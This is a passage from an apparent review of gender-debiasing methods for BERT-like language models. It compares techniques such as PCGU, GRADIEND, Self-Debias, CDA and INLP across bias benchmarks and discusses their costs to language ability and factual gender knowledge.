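Yu and colleagues start from the idea that some groups of weights contribute much more to bias than others. Their method, partitioned contrastive gradient unlearning (PCGU), uses 240 pairs of sentences from Winogender that differ only in a pronoun. A typical pair is "The surgeon could not operate on his patient" and the same sentence with "her".

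For each version, the program computes a gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each weight on the probability of the pronoun. It divides the model's weight matrices into rows or columns. The smaller BERT has about 114,000 groups when divided by rows. For each group i, the program then compares the two gradients:

similarity(i) = cosine of the angle between gᵢ(his) and gᵢ(her)

Weights that handle grammar should affect both pronouns in much the same way, so the cosine should be close to 1. If a change that makes "his" more likely makes "her" less likely, the cosine is close to −1. The program selects the k groups with the lowest cosines, freezes all the others, and updates the selected ones:

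new weights = old weights − α × gradient of P(advantaged pronoun)

Here α is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. The advantaged pronoun is the one that refers to the occupation more often in news text. For surgeons, it is the male pronoun, about 96 percent of the time. PCGU therefore needs these statistics as well as the sentence pairs. One pass through the pairs takes about 16 seconds when the matrices are divided by rows.

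The table compares PCGU with the same training applied to all weights. The scores cover race and religion as well as gender.

| Model | Version | StereoSet stereotype score (target 50) | Language modelling score (target 100) | CrowS-Pairs score (target 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Original | 56.9 | 87.3 | 55.1 |
| BERT | PCGU, 3,000 groups | 53.4 | 83.7 | 54.8 |
| BERT | All weights | 51.3 | 59.6 | 54.4 |
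| RoBERTa | Original | 62.5 | 91.7 | 59.3 |
| RoBERTa | PCGU, 22,000 groups | 57.0 | 83.9 | 58.4 |
| RoBERTa | All weights | 54.2 | 68.3 | 53.6 |

Selecting weights clearly protected language ability, though RoBERTa still lost almost 8 points. It is less certain that the selected weights store the bias. Updating fewer weights should do less damage whichever ones they are, so the best control would be to update the same number of randomly chosen groups. Yu and colleagues found this too slow to study properly. They report only that choosing individual weights at random gave results similar to updating all of them.

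Scores on CrowS-Pairs barely changed. Yu and colleagues explain that PCGU lowers the probability of a pronoun, which is much closer to what StereoSet measures than to what CrowS-Pairs measures. They also used half of StereoSet to decide when to stop training and tested on the other half, so the improvement on StereoSet probably overstates how well the method works.

Stopping PCGU at the right time is important because the method keeps lowering the probability of "his" for surgeons even after "her" has become more likely. Yu and colleagues tried using the model's predictions at each step to decide which pronoun to make less likely. This should prevent the problem, but the models stayed about as biased as before.

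Lowering one pronoun's probability could raise that of words such as "the" instead of the other pronoun. This did not happen in the one example with published figures, "The professor had to write ___ keynote", where the combined probability of "his" and "her" rose from 7 to 10 percent and that of "a" and "the" fell from 88 to 86 percent. PCGU also left the predictions for "Men run ___ than women do" almost unchanged, with "faster" at about 90 percent before and after. Neither example tests whether the model still chooses the right pronoun when the sentence states a gender.

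### GRADIEND: one number for gender

PCGU selects weights again for every batch of sentences. *GRADIEND* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2025) instead trains a small network to learn a single gender feature from many gradients, then uses that network to edit the model once.

The training sentences contain a name that indicates the pronoun, as in "Alice explained the vision as best ___ could". The program computes one gradient for the expected pronoun, "she", and one for the alternative, "he". Subtracting them cancels the changes that both pronouns need and leaves those related to gender. The network learns to predict this difference from the gradient g for the expected pronoun, but has to pass all the information through a single number, h:

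h = tanh(a · g + b)

predicted difference = h × c + d

The tanh function keeps h between −1 and 1. The lists a, c and d each contain one number for every weight that GRADIEND can edit, so the network is about three times as large as the part of the model it edits. Drechsel and Herbold do not let GRADIEND edit the word-prediction layers, so any change must be in the layers that a task system would also use.

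If the method works, h should be near one extreme for female pronouns, near the other for male ones, and near zero for words unrelated to gender. The correlation between h and the expected values was 0.96 for the smaller BERT on gendered words, but 0.71 when the test included neutral words. For RoBERTa, the correlations were 1.00 and 0.95. The network therefore separates the two genders well, but in BERT it also responds to some neutral words.

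To debias the model, the program chooses a value for h and a learning rate α, and adds the resulting change to the weights:

new weights = old weights + α × (h × c + d)

In BERT, the predictions move towards "he" when h and the learning rate α have the same sign, and towards "she" when the signs differ. Drechsel and Herbold tried 15 values of h with 16 learning rates and kept the version with the best combined score. The score is higher when the model is accurate on sentences without gendered words, gives the two genders similar probabilities, and gives them a high total probability. The total is included because a version could otherwise score well by making "he" and "she" equally unlikely. GRADIEND combined with INLP ranked first for gender in Drechsel and Herbold's comparison of debiasing methods.

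GRADIEND can still damage a model's handling of factual gender. It learns a gender direction from sentences in which "Alice" indicates "she", and debiasing along that direction weakens this kind of link. It also assumes that the same direction controls stereotypes about nurses and engineers, although the training sentences are not chosen for mentioning occupations. The method needs carefully filtered text with no other clues to gender. Drechsel and Herbold were less strict with the data for religion, where "Christian" can also be a name, and think this partly explains the weaker results there.

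### RobustDebias: training on the hardest sentences

Further training normally minimises the average loss, so a model can do well overall while predicting badly for a small group of sentences. Distributionally robust optimisation instead minimises the loss of the worst group:

best weights = those that minimise the largest value, over all groups, of the average loss within a group

In RobustDebias, Gandhi and colleagues adapt this to debiasing. They use HolisticBias, a collection of template sentences about people, with 594 descriptions in 13 categories such as age and religion. They hide the word for the person, such as "dads", and train the model to fill in the blank. A second network sorts the sentences into six groups based on the model's vectors and gives more weight to sentences from rarer categories. The model then learns mainly from the sentences with the largest losses in these groups.

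The table shows BERT after training on 157,076 sentences about gender, race and religion. StereoSet covers several kinds of bias, while the other two columns cover only gender.

| Training | StereoSet stereotype score (target 50) | Language modelling score (target 100) | CrowS-Pairs, gender (target 50) | SEAT, gender (target 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 59.2 | 83.8 | 57.7 | 0.62 |
| RobustDebias | 52.3 | 85.4 | 52.3 | 0.25 |

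Both versions were trained on the same sentences, so the training objective must account for most of the difference. Gandhi and colleagues do not report scores for BERT without this extra training. Nadeem and colleagues measured 58.3 for stereotyping and 85.4 for language modelling in the original model. This suggests that RobustDebias reduced bias with little loss of language modelling ability, though the two studies may have used different test settings.

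It is harder to explain why the method works. The groups reflect kinds of bias, such as gender or religion, rather than men and women separately, so making the model equally good at sentences about gender and sentences about religion would not by itself make "he" and "she" equally likely. Sentences can also have a large loss because they are strangely worded, and extra training on those would have little to do with bias.

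RobustDebias does not need hand-written lists of word pairs, but it needs a data set whose categories people have already labelled. The mix of categories affects the result. When Gandhi and colleagues added more than 500,000 sentences about age, ability and body type, BERT's stereotype score was 56.5, compared with 63.9 after ordinary training on the same text. The method still helped, but more of the bias that StereoSet measures remained than without the added sentences.

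### Self-Debias: correcting the probabilities

*Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing* (Schick, Udupa and Schütze, 2021) introduces Self-Debias, a method that changes the model's predictions without further training. The model predicts each word twice, once from the original text and once with a sentence in front that encourages bias. For gender, this sentence is "The following text discriminates against people because of their gender:". If a word becomes more likely after this sentence, the method treats it as biased and lowers its original probability.

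For each word w, the program computes

Δ(w) = P(w | text) − P(w | added sentence and text)

and then a scaling factor:

s(w) = 1 if Δ(w) ≥ 0, and e^(λΔ(w)) if Δ(w) < 0

The corrected probability is proportional to s(w) × P(w | text). The constant λ sets how strong the correction is. Suppose a word has a probability of 0.04 normally and 0.08 after the added sentence, and λ is 50:

1. Δ = 0.04 − 0.08 = −0.04.
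2. s = e^(50 × −0.04) = e^(−2) ≈ 0.135.
3. The word's probability becomes 0.04 × 0.135 ≈ 0.0054.
4. The program divides all the probabilities by their new total so that they add up to 1. If no other word changed, this word ends at 0.0056.

In their experiments, Schick and colleagues never let the factor fall below 0.01.

Self-Debias adds a sentence that asks for biased text, because language models of this kind often process "not" incorrectly. A request for text that is "not sexist" would also make sexism the topic and so affect every word. With Self-Debias, words that the added sentence does not make more likely keep the same probabilities relative to each other.

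The method needs no training text or word lists, only a short description of the bias. It does rely on the model being able to recognise that bias. Schick and colleagues tested this ability on the GPT-2 and T5 models, using toxic text. The largest T5 was right 87.3 percent of the time, but the smallest GPT-2, which is about the size of the smaller BERT, did no better than chance. They did not run this test on BERT or RoBERTa, but they did measure the effect of Self-Debias on the two models' CrowS-Pairs scores, with λ at 50:

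| CrowS-Pairs category | Smaller BERT, before | after | Larger BERT, before | after | Larger RoBERTa, before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 58.0 | 51.9 | 55.3 | 54.2 | 58.4 | 54.2 |
| Socioeconomic status and occupation | 59.9 | 60.5 | 56.4 | 51.2 | 66.9 | 64.5 |
| Sexual orientation | 67.9 | 77.4 | 65.5 | 69.1 | 64.3 | 67.9 |
| All nine categories | 60.5 | 56.8 | 59.7 | 56.4 | 65.5 | 58.8 |

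The gender score improved in all three models, but for the larger BERT the change amounts to about three of the 262 pairs. Scores for sexual orientation worsened in every model. Schick and colleagues point out that both sentences in a pair can be discriminatory, so a prompt about discrimination does not separate them. RoBERTa improved most overall, possibly because it was trained on more biased text and could recognise it better. Its predictions on ordinary text became somewhat worse, with pseudo-perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rising from 8.6 to 9.7. Setting λ to 10 almost avoided this increase, but the overall score then fell only to 61.7.

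Self-Debias can reduce the pronoun gap by making both pronouns unlikely, because a sentence about gender discrimination may raise the probability of all gendered words. Suppose "he" rises from 0.30 to 0.36 and "she" from 0.20 to 0.24, while no other word becomes more likely. With λ at 50, the corrected probabilities are about 0.03 for "he" and 0.05 for "she". The gap shrinks from 10 percentage points to about 2, but "she" is now nearly twice as likely as "he", and the model will usually fill the blank with some other word. CrowS-Pairs would not detect this because its scoring rule never masks the pronoun.

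The example also shows that the correction depends on the absolute rise in probability. Both pronouns became 20 percent more likely, but "he" received the larger penalty because it was already more common. A rare word whose probability rose tenfold, from 0.001 to 0.01, would lose much less, keeping about 64 percent of its original probability.

Self-Debias cannot help a fine-tuned classifier, such as one that sorts biographies by occupation, because it changes only the word probabilities, which such a classifier never uses. Consistent with this, Lan and colleagues found that BERT's SEAT effect size for gender, which depends on the vectors, was 0.621 with and without Self-Debias. Drechsel and Herbold also consider the method unsuitable for GLUE and similar tasks.

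## Comparisons of the methods and their costs

Most of the results so far come from researchers testing their own methods, using different models, training text and scoring rules. Meade and colleagues instead applied five of the methods to the same models and scored them all the same way. The final version of their survey appeared in 2022, and later studies still use it as a baseline.

### Five methods on the same BERT

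The table shows results for the smaller BERT model after gender debiasing. SEAT is the average absolute effect size over six gender tests. The StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs stereotype scores cover only the gender items. The pseudo-perplexities, which measure prediction errors on Wikipedia articles, come from the survey's first version (2021), and the other figures come from its final version. Self-Debias has no SEAT or GLUE score because it changes only word predictions.

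| Version | SEAT (target 0) | StereoSet (target 50) | CrowS-Pairs (target 50) | Pseudo-perplexity (lower is better) | Language modelling score (target 100) | GLUE (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.620 | 60.28 | 57.25 | 4.39 | 84.17 | 77.74 |
| CDA | 0.722 | 59.61 | 56.11 | 4.22 | 83.08 | 77.52 |
| Dropout | 0.765 | 60.66 | 55.34 | 4.35 | 83.04 | 76.28 |
| INLP | 0.204 | 57.25 | 51.15 | 5.83 | 80.63 | 76.76 |
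| SentenceDebias | 0.434 | 59.37 | 52.29 | 4.41 | 84.20 | 77.81 |
| Self-Debias | – | 59.34 | 52.29 | 5.38 | 84.09 | – |

How the methods rank depends on the benchmark. Dropout moved BERT closer to the target on CrowS-Pairs but further from it on SEAT and StereoSet. CDA slightly improved both stereotype scores (CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet) but worsened the SEAT score. INLP had the best result on all three bias measures, but it also had the lowest language modelling score and raised perplexity 33 percent above the original model's. Some of its improvement on the stereotype scores may therefore come from lost language ability.

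The ranking of the methods differs again in other models. In ALBERT, CDA produced the best StereoSet score (55.9, down from 59.9), but the language modelling score fell from 89.8 to 77.1. In RoBERTa, SentenceDebias did best on CrowS-Pairs (52.1, down from 60.2) and INLP did best on StereoSet (60.8, down from 66.3).

Meade and colleagues nevertheless consider Self-Debias the most promising of the five, because it lowered both stereotype scores while the model remained good at language. It also lowered BERT's CrowS-Pairs scores for other kinds of bias, from 62.3 to 56.7 for race and from 62.9 to 56.2 for religion. INLP, by contrast, raised the race score to 68.0, and SentenceDebias left it almost unchanged.

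For gender alone, the case for Self-Debias is weaker. SentenceDebias matched it on both stereotype scores and lowered the SEAT score, with almost no change in perplexity or GLUE. Self-Debias raised perplexity by 22 percent. The language modelling score does not reflect this increase because it only measures whether the model rates a sensible word as more likely than an absurd one. Self-Debias also failed on ALBERT, where it moved both stereotype scores further from 50.

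### How many sentences the differences represent

The survey's percentages for BERT all correspond to whole numbers of the 262 gender pairs in CrowS-Pairs. The original BERT preferred the stereotypical sentence in 150 pairs. That number fell to 147 after CDA, 145 after dropout, 137 after either SentenceDebias or Self-Debias, and 134 after INLP. A balanced model would prefer it in 131 pairs.

The standard error shows how much such a percentage would typically vary if someone had written a different set of pairs of the same kind:

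standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

For BERT, p is 0.5725 and n is 262, which gives a standard error of 3.1 percentage points, or 8 pairs. The 95 percent interval runs from 51.3 to 63.2 percent, so BERT's stereotypical lean is just large enough to distinguish from no lean, which would be 50 percent. Every debiased score except INLP's lies inside the same interval.

That comparison is too strict because the original and debiased models were tested on the same 262 pairs. A fairer test counts the pairs on which the model's preference changed after debiasing. If a method had no effect on bias, each change would be equally likely to increase or reduce it.

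Neither CDA's net improvement of three pairs nor dropout's of five can reach the usual 5 percent significance threshold, whatever happened to the individual pairs. The evidence would be strongest if only those pairs had changed, all in the right direction. But if each change were equally likely to go either way, three changes would all go the same way 25 percent of the time, and five would do so 6 percent of the time.

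INLP's net improvement of 16 pairs would be statistically significant if fewer than about 60 pairs changed in total. SentenceDebias and Self-Debias each had a net improvement of 13 pairs, which would be significant if fewer than about 40 changed. The survey gives only the final percentages, not the number of pairs that changed, so it is unclear whether any of these three improvements is significant.

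Results also vary with the random seed used in training. Meade and colleagues repeated CDA and dropout with three seeds and measured StereoSet scores. BERT's score averaged 59.45 after CDA, with a standard deviation of 0.16, a tiny but consistent improvement from 60.28. After dropout it averaged 60.27, which is no improvement. ALBERT's score varied more, averaging 56.86 after CDA with a standard deviation of 1.39. These figures do not cover differences between pretrained copies of a model.

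### Why SEAT scores for the same model disagree

Doughman, Shehata and colleagues (2023), in *Can a Prediction’s Rank Offer a More Accurate Quantification of Bias?*, report an average SEAT effect size of 0.35 for BERT and 0.25 after CDA. Meade and colleagues report 0.620 and 0.722 in the final version of their survey. CDA therefore appears to reduce bias in the first study and increase it in the second, and the two studies also give quite different scores for untreated BERT.

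The lower figures probably come from earlier work. All nine SEAT averages that Doughman and colleagues list are identical to those Guo and colleagues published with Auto-Debias a year earlier. Guo and colleagues do not state where their 0.35 for BERT comes from, but it matches the 0.354 that Liang and colleagues measured for SentenceDebias.

The choice of vector most likely explains the gap between 0.35 and 0.620. Liang and colleagues represented each sentence by its CLS vector, while Meade and colleagues presumably used the same token averages for SEAT as for INLP and SentenceDebias. The two numbers would then come from different vectors in the same network. The difference is largest on one of the tests comparing mathematics with art, where BERT's effect size is 0.25 in Guo and colleagues' table and 0.94 in the survey.

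The disagreement about CDA has more to do with which models the researchers compared:

| Figures from | BERT | CDA | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-Debias study | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Survey, first version (2021) | 0.620 | 0.383 | 0.414 |
| Survey, final version (2022) | 0.620 | 0.722 | 0.765 |

For CDA and dropout, Guo and colleagues used the models that Webster and colleagues had released. Both are versions of the larger BERT, and the CDA model was trained on swapped text throughout its pretraining. Guo and colleagues' own experiments used the smaller BERT, so the 0.35 presumably comes from that model. If so, the models that scored 0.35 and 0.25 differ in size and pretraining as well as in CDA, and we can't tell how much of the drop CDA caused.

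In the final version of the survey, Meade and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training the smaller BERT for another 2,000 steps on a tenth of Wikipedia with the gendered words swapped. But they compared it with a BERT that had no extra training, so the additional steps, rather than the swapping, could have caused the increase in SEAT. Dropout training on the same amount of ordinary text raised SEAT by a similar amount, which supports this explanation.

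In the survey's first version, by contrast, CDA and dropout both lowered SEAT scores considerably. INLP left BERT's CrowS-Pairs score at 57.6 in the first version but lowered it to 51.2 in the final one, while the results for SentenceDebias and Self-Debias hardly changed. A single SEAT result for CDA is weak evidence about the method in general, because the same researchers reached opposite conclusions with the same test and the same starting BERT model after changing how they applied CDA.

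### GRADIEND and combinations of methods

Drechsel and Herbold published a broader comparison with GRADIEND in 2025. It covers four masked models (BERT-base, BERT-large, RoBERTa and DistilBERT), GPT-2 and two versions of LLaMA. They also tested methods that change the weights in combination with methods that edit the vectors afterwards.

Because the benchmarks often disagree, Drechsel and Herbold ranked the methods on StereoSet and SEAT for each model and averaged the ranks. They scaled the ranks so that higher is better. The last column shows the average change in the StereoSet language modelling score, in percentage points.

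| Version | Average rank | StereoSet rank | SEAT rank | Change in language modelling score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRADIEND + INLP | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.84 | −0.39 |
| CDA + INLP | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.73 | +0.97 |
| INLP | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.72 | +0.10 |
| SentenceDebias | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.72 | −0.52 |
| GRADIEND | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.42 | −0.73 |
| CDA | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.45 | +0.23 |
| Self-Debias | 0.41 | 0.41 | – | −9.65 |
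| LEACE | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.41 | −0.49 |
| GRADIEND, biased towards women | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.21 | −0.75 |
| GRADIEND, biased towards men | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.44 | −0.33 |
| Dropout | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 | −2.11 |
| Original model | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.23 | – |

Combining methods helped, since GRADIEND alone ranked only slightly above CDA, but GRADIEND with INLP ranked well above everything else. INLP was also the best single method, as it was for BERT in the survey, and this time it did not worsen language modelling on average. LEACE ranked far below INLP despite its mathematical guarantee. This may be because LEACE removes only one direction when there are two genders, while INLP removes many, some of which may contain stereotypes that the gender labels do not capture.

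In Drechsel and Herbold's tests, Self-Debias lowered language modelling scores by almost 10 points on average across seven models, compared with less than a tenth of a point for BERT in Meade and colleagues' survey. The LLaMA models, which the survey did not include, may account for much of the loss. Drechsel and Herbold tested CDA and dropout only on the five smaller models, so the averages for those two methods exclude the LLaMA models.

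A good rank in Drechsel and Herbold's comparison doesn't show whether a method removed a bias or added another that offsets it. They used GRADIEND to build one model that deliberately favors women and one that deliberately favors men, and both ranked above the original model, which came last. The model biased towards women even did slightly better on StereoSet than the balanced one. This can happen because a general shift towards women cancels some stereotypes about men in a count of pairs. These results cast doubt on Drechsel and Herbold's view that the original's last place is evidence that every method reduces bias.

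Ranks also don't show the size of an improvement. A method that lowers the stereotype score by half a point on every model can rank as high as one that lowers it by five. To judge the size, Drechsel and Herbold computed bootstrap intervals for each model, which estimate the margin of error by scoring many random resamples of the test data. For race and religion, no method improved SEAT significantly. Among the methods that change the weights, only GRADIEND achieved any significant improvement on those two biases, and only on particular models, such as RoBERTa for Christians and Muslims. The average ranks for gender have no such margin of error, so the order of methods with similar ranks, such as GRADIEND and CDA, could easily be due to chance.

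### Damage that GLUE does not detect

GLUE results suggest that debiasing does little harm to performance on language-understanding tasks. In Meade and colleagues' table, no method lowered BERT's average by more than 1.5 points. Most of the change comes from one task, WNLI, which tests whether a model can identify what a pronoun refers to. INLP lowered the WNLI score from 43.7 to 32.9, but WNLI has only 71 test examples, and the original BERT already scored below chance on them. Without WNLI, INLP raised the average slightly, from 82.0 to 82.2. Dropout still lowered it, from 82.0 to 81.2, mainly because the model became worse at judging grammar.

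Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2023), in *The Impact of Debiasing on the Performance of Language Models*, argue that average GLUE scores are reassuring partly because many of the benchmark's examples do not mention women or occupations. If a debiasing method damages a model's handling of "she" or "nurse", the model's score will not fall much on examples that contain neither word.

They applied CDA, dropout and Context-Debias to the smaller BERT while fine-tuning it for each GLUE task. They then scored the models on all the examples and again on only those containing female words, male words or occupations. Female words appeared in 17 to 41 percent of examples, depending on the task, and occupations in 8 to 34 percent. The table shows the change in score compared with the original BERT on five of the nine tasks:

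| Task | Examples with female words | CDA, all | CDA, female words | Context-Debias, all | Context-Debias, female words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence grammatical? | 174 of 1,043 | −1.36 | −3.42 | −0.32 | −0.86 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 3,467 of 9,832 | −0.55 | −0.90 | −0.05 | −0.47 |
| Does the passage answer the question? | 2,149 of 5,463 | −1.13 | −1.42 | +0.25 | −0.19 |
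| Do two questions mean the same? | 7,415 of 40,430 | −0.21 | −0.69 | +0.14 | −0.12 |
| Is the film review positive? | 187 of 872 | −0.11 | −0.81 | +0.22 | −0.15 |

On three of these tasks, Context-Debias seems to improve the model on the full set of examples, but not on the examples with female words. For all three methods and all nine tasks in the study, the result was worse on examples with female words than on the full set.

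Some of the differences are too small to mean much. A drop of 0.81 points on 187 film reviews amounts to one or two more errors. Results on the larger tasks are more convincing. If the scores for the question task are percentages of correct answers, CDA caused about 85 additional errors, about 51 of them in the 18 percent of examples with female words.

Kaneko and colleagues also varied the share of training examples with swapped genders from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. On the three largest tasks, performance on examples with gendered words or occupations dropped further as the share increased. On the full sets for two of those tasks, the size of the drop varied without a clear trend. They attribute the drop to swaps that ignore context, such as those in sentences about pregnancy.

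They found male words in 5,371 of the 5,463 question-answering examples, which is implausibly many. The search may have matched parts of words, such as the "he" in "the". If it did, the female counts are probably too high as well, and the groups contain many examples unrelated to gender. These would dilute the measured damage, so the real damage to gendered examples would be larger than the table suggests.

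The losses are still modest, around one point on most tasks. But GLUE was not designed to test a model's knowledge of gender, so models can often answer even its gendered examples without it.

### Loss of factual gender

DiFair tests this knowledge directly. As the first section described, it has sentences that state a person's gender and sentences that do not. For each one, Zakizadeh and colleagues find the likeliest male word and the likeliest female word for the blank, and take the difference between their probabilities:

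gap = | P(likeliest male word) − P(likeliest female word) |

The overall score combines the average gaps for the two kinds of sentence, both as percentages:

specific score = average gap in sentences that state a gender

neutral score = 100 − average gap in sentences that do not

overall score = 2 × specific × neutral ÷ (specific + neutral)

This formula, the harmonic mean, gives a low result if either part is low, so a model that gives men and women equal probability everywhere scores 0. A person who did the task scored 93.9.

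The table gives results for the smaller BERT, with the neutral score converted back into a gap. ADELE is a variant of CDA that adds small modules to the model and trains them on gender-swapped text.

| Version | Gap, no gender stated (target 0) | Gap, gender stated (target 100) | Overall score (target 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 36.1 | 58.0 | 60.8 |
| CDA | 13.6 | 34.1 | 48.9 |
| ADELE | 19.8 | 34.3 | 48.1 |
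| Dropout | 31.4 | 55.2 | 61.2 |
| Context-Debias | 39.5 | 59.5 | 60.0 |
| Auto-Debias | 8.2 | 13.9 | 24.2 |

The methods that reduced stereotypes most also removed the most factual gender information. Auto-Debias cut the gap by about three quarters both where the sentence stated no gender and where it did, so it weakened stereotyped guesses and conclusions based on the sentence almost equally. CDA was more selective, with cuts of 62 percent and 41 percent respectively. Its overall score still fell because the harmonic mean is more sensitive to the lower of its two component scores, and the score for factual gender was already the lower one.

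Zakizadeh and colleagues published 15 results for debiased versions of five models. Only three of these versions scored better overall than the original model. All three were debiased with dropout, and the largest improvement was 1.6 points.

The specific score measures the gap between the genders but ignores which gender the model favors, so a model that confidently called a mother "he" would score as well as one that called her "she". The real loss of factual gender could be larger or smaller than the table shows.

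Zakizadeh and colleagues also checked whether the debiased models still put gendered words in the blanks. In sentences that state a gender, the smaller BERT's top guess before debiasing was a gendered word, right or wrong, 80 percent of the time. This fell to 71 percent after CDA and 63 percent after Auto-Debias. They conclude that debiased models mostly still find suitable words but give them too little probability. RoBERTa with ADELE is a clear exception, since its figure fell from 80 to 16 percent.

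Doughman and colleagues found the same loss of probability with a different test. They collected 572 sexist sentences, mostly from Twitter, and hid the gendered word in each, as in "I dont think a ___ should have to do housework". In the original BERT, the most likely male and female words each had an average probability of 0.053. Auto-Debias reduced these averages to 0.004 for the male word and 0.002 for the female word.

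After Auto-Debias, the gap between the probabilities of the male and female words was tiny, but the male word was about twice as likely as the female one, whereas the two had been equally likely before. The gendered words also stayed fairly high in the model's list of guesses. On average, the male word fell from about 14th to 25th and the female word from about 14th to 28th. Doughman and colleagues conclude that Auto-Debias mainly lowers the probabilities of gendered words and leaves their order much as it was.

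This helps explain why Auto-Debias had the best SEAT average in Guo and colleagues' comparison, 0.14, but the worst overall score on DiFair. Guo and colleagues report that they could bring SEAT very close to zero with more training, prompts and word pairs, but the model became worse at language.

CDA has one benefit that the stereotype benchmarks don't detect. Zakizadeh and colleagues varied the dates in their neutral sentences and found that most models favored one gender more strongly the earlier the date was. CDA and ADELE largely removed this effect, while dropout and Context-Debias did not.

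### Attempts to keep factual gender

Limisiewicz and Mareček's *Don't Forget About Pronouns* (2022) aims to remove gender bias from language models without losing factual gender information. Context-Debias similarly includes a loss term meant to preserve what the model already knows.

On DiFair, Context-Debias preserved factual gender in the smaller BERT, but the gap in neutral sentences grew slightly. It did better on RoBERTa, where it cut the gap by 26 percent in neutral sentences and by only 8 percent in those that state a gender. However, in Kaneko and Bollegala's own tests, RoBERTa performed much worse on language tasks after debiasing.

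Dropout was the most selective method on RoBERTa, although nothing in its design protects factual gender. It reduced the gap by 21 percent in neutral sentences and by 1 percent in sentences where gender is factual. CDA had been selective on BERT, but on RoBERTa it reduced the gap more in the factual sentences (43 percent) than in the neutral ones (35 percent).

Dropout did not work as well on every model. In the larger BERT, it reduced the gap in sentences that state a gender from 64.8 to 19.7, and the overall score fell from 61.6 to 32.4. Zakizadeh and colleagues suspect that dropout disabled the few pathways this copy of the model used to represent gender. They also mention randomness in training as a possible explanation. To tell the two apart, they would need to repeat the experiment on several copies of BERT.

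## What gender information survives inside the representations

The stereotype benchmarks and DiFair mostly score a model's word predictions. A classifier built on the model uses the vectors the model computes those predictions from, and these vectors may still separate nurses from engineers by gender. Researchers therefore probe the vectors directly with clustering programs or small classifiers.

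### Gender in the distances between words

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested two debiasing methods for static word vectors. The first, hard debiasing, which Bartl and Leavy used, removes a gender direction from the vector of every word that has no gender by definition. The second, GN-GloVe, trains new vectors that concentrate gender in their last number, then drops that number.

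Gonen and Goldberg labelled words as male-leaning or female-leaning by their position along the gender direction in the original vectors, leaving out words such as "mother". They then ran three main tests:

- **Clustering.** A program split the 1,000 most gendered words into two groups without seeing the labels. The score is the percentage of words whose group matched their label.
- **Classifier.** A non-linear classifier learned from 1,000 gendered words and predicted the lean of 4,000 others.
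- **Neighbours.** For each profession, they counted the male-leaning words among its nearest neighbours and correlated the count with the profession's original lean.

| Test | Hard debiasing, before | after | GN-GloVe, before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering accuracy | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier accuracy | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Neighbour correlation, professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

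Words stay grouped because removing one direction hardly changes the distances between neutral words. Suppose the vectors for "nurse" and "receptionist" have length 1 and a cosine of 0.60, and each has a component of 0.2 along the gender direction. That direction contributes 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 to the cosine. Removing it lowers the cosine to 0.58, after adjusting for the slightly shorter vectors. "Nurse" is then no closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". Gonen and Goldberg worry that a program for screening job applications could learn to favor some male-associated words and extend that preference to neighbouring words, without using any word that states a gender.

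However, words can be neighbours for reasons unrelated to gender. Nurses and caregivers do similar work, so a cluster of caring jobs would match the gender labels even if the vectors encoded only the work. The clustering test can't distinguish between these explanations. The difference may not matter much for the screening program, since it could disadvantage women through either kind of similarity.

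### From static vectors to BERT

*Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* repeats the clustering test with 91 professions that crowdworkers rated as stereotypically male or female. The study also debiases BERT, but it applies this test only to static Word2Vec vectors.

| Static vectors | Clustering accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 58.0% |
| Hard debiasing | 58.3% |
| Double hard debiasing | 57.1% |
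| RAN-Debias | 55.4% |
| Each pair of gendered words merged into one word | 59.7% |
| Names masked | 58.4% |
| Gender encoded explicitly | 57.4% |
| Names masked and gender encoded explicitly | 51.6% |

Name masking replaces common first names in the training text with a placeholder. Explicit encoding adds a task in which the model must tell from a word's vector whether the word is male, female or neutral by definition, so it learns to treat "nurse" as neutral. Neither change did much alone, but together they brought the score close to 50 percent. The researchers conclude that names are the main carriers of bias, partly because "nanny" and "hairdresser" still had female names as neighbours after explicit encoding. The scores are weak evidence for this, since masking names alone had no benefit.

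The test also had little bias to detect. The researchers matched clusters to genders in whichever way gave the higher score, so a random split would average about 54 percent, close to the original 58 percent. Gonen and Goldberg started near 100 percent because they used the vectors themselves to choose the most gendered words. The 2024 study used human ratings instead and trained on much less text.

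For BERT, the researchers tried two kinds of further training. In one, the model had to predict hidden nouns without using the gendered words in the sentence, and hidden gendered words without using the nouns. Combined with a penalty for scoring "he" and "she" differently, this made the two pronouns' scores nearly equal for most occupations. In the other, BERT learned to predict swapped or neutral gender labels. It then treated the pronouns equally but gave both very low probabilities in "___ is a doctor". The researchers suspect that this training removed all the information BERT needs to predict a gendered pronoun from a neutral word. Low probabilities alone don't prove that, because the word-prediction layer could produce them even if the vectors fed into it still encode gender.

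Gonen and Goldberg's tests are harder to apply to models like BERT, because a word has a different vector in every sentence. *Evaluating the Underlying Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (Basta, Costa-jussà and Casas, 2019) applied them to ELMo, an older model whose vectors also depend on the sentence but which is not a masked language model. Without any debiasing, clustering accuracy was only 70.1 percent, but a classifier reached 85.6 percent and the neighbour correlation for professions was 0.89. ELMo therefore looked much less gendered on the clustering test than on the other two.

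Levy, Goldman and Tsarfaty (2023), in *Is Probing All You Need?*, ran the neighbour test on BERT itself. They debiased its vectors with RLACE, which looks for a projection from which no linear classifier can predict gender. To avoid counting factual gender, they left out every sentence containing an explicitly gendered word.

| Test on BERT's vectors | Before RLACE | After RLACE |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, accuracy | 99.95% | 48.7% |
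| Association with career and family words, effect size | 1.17 | 1.13 |
| Neighbour correlation | 0.638 | 0.601 |

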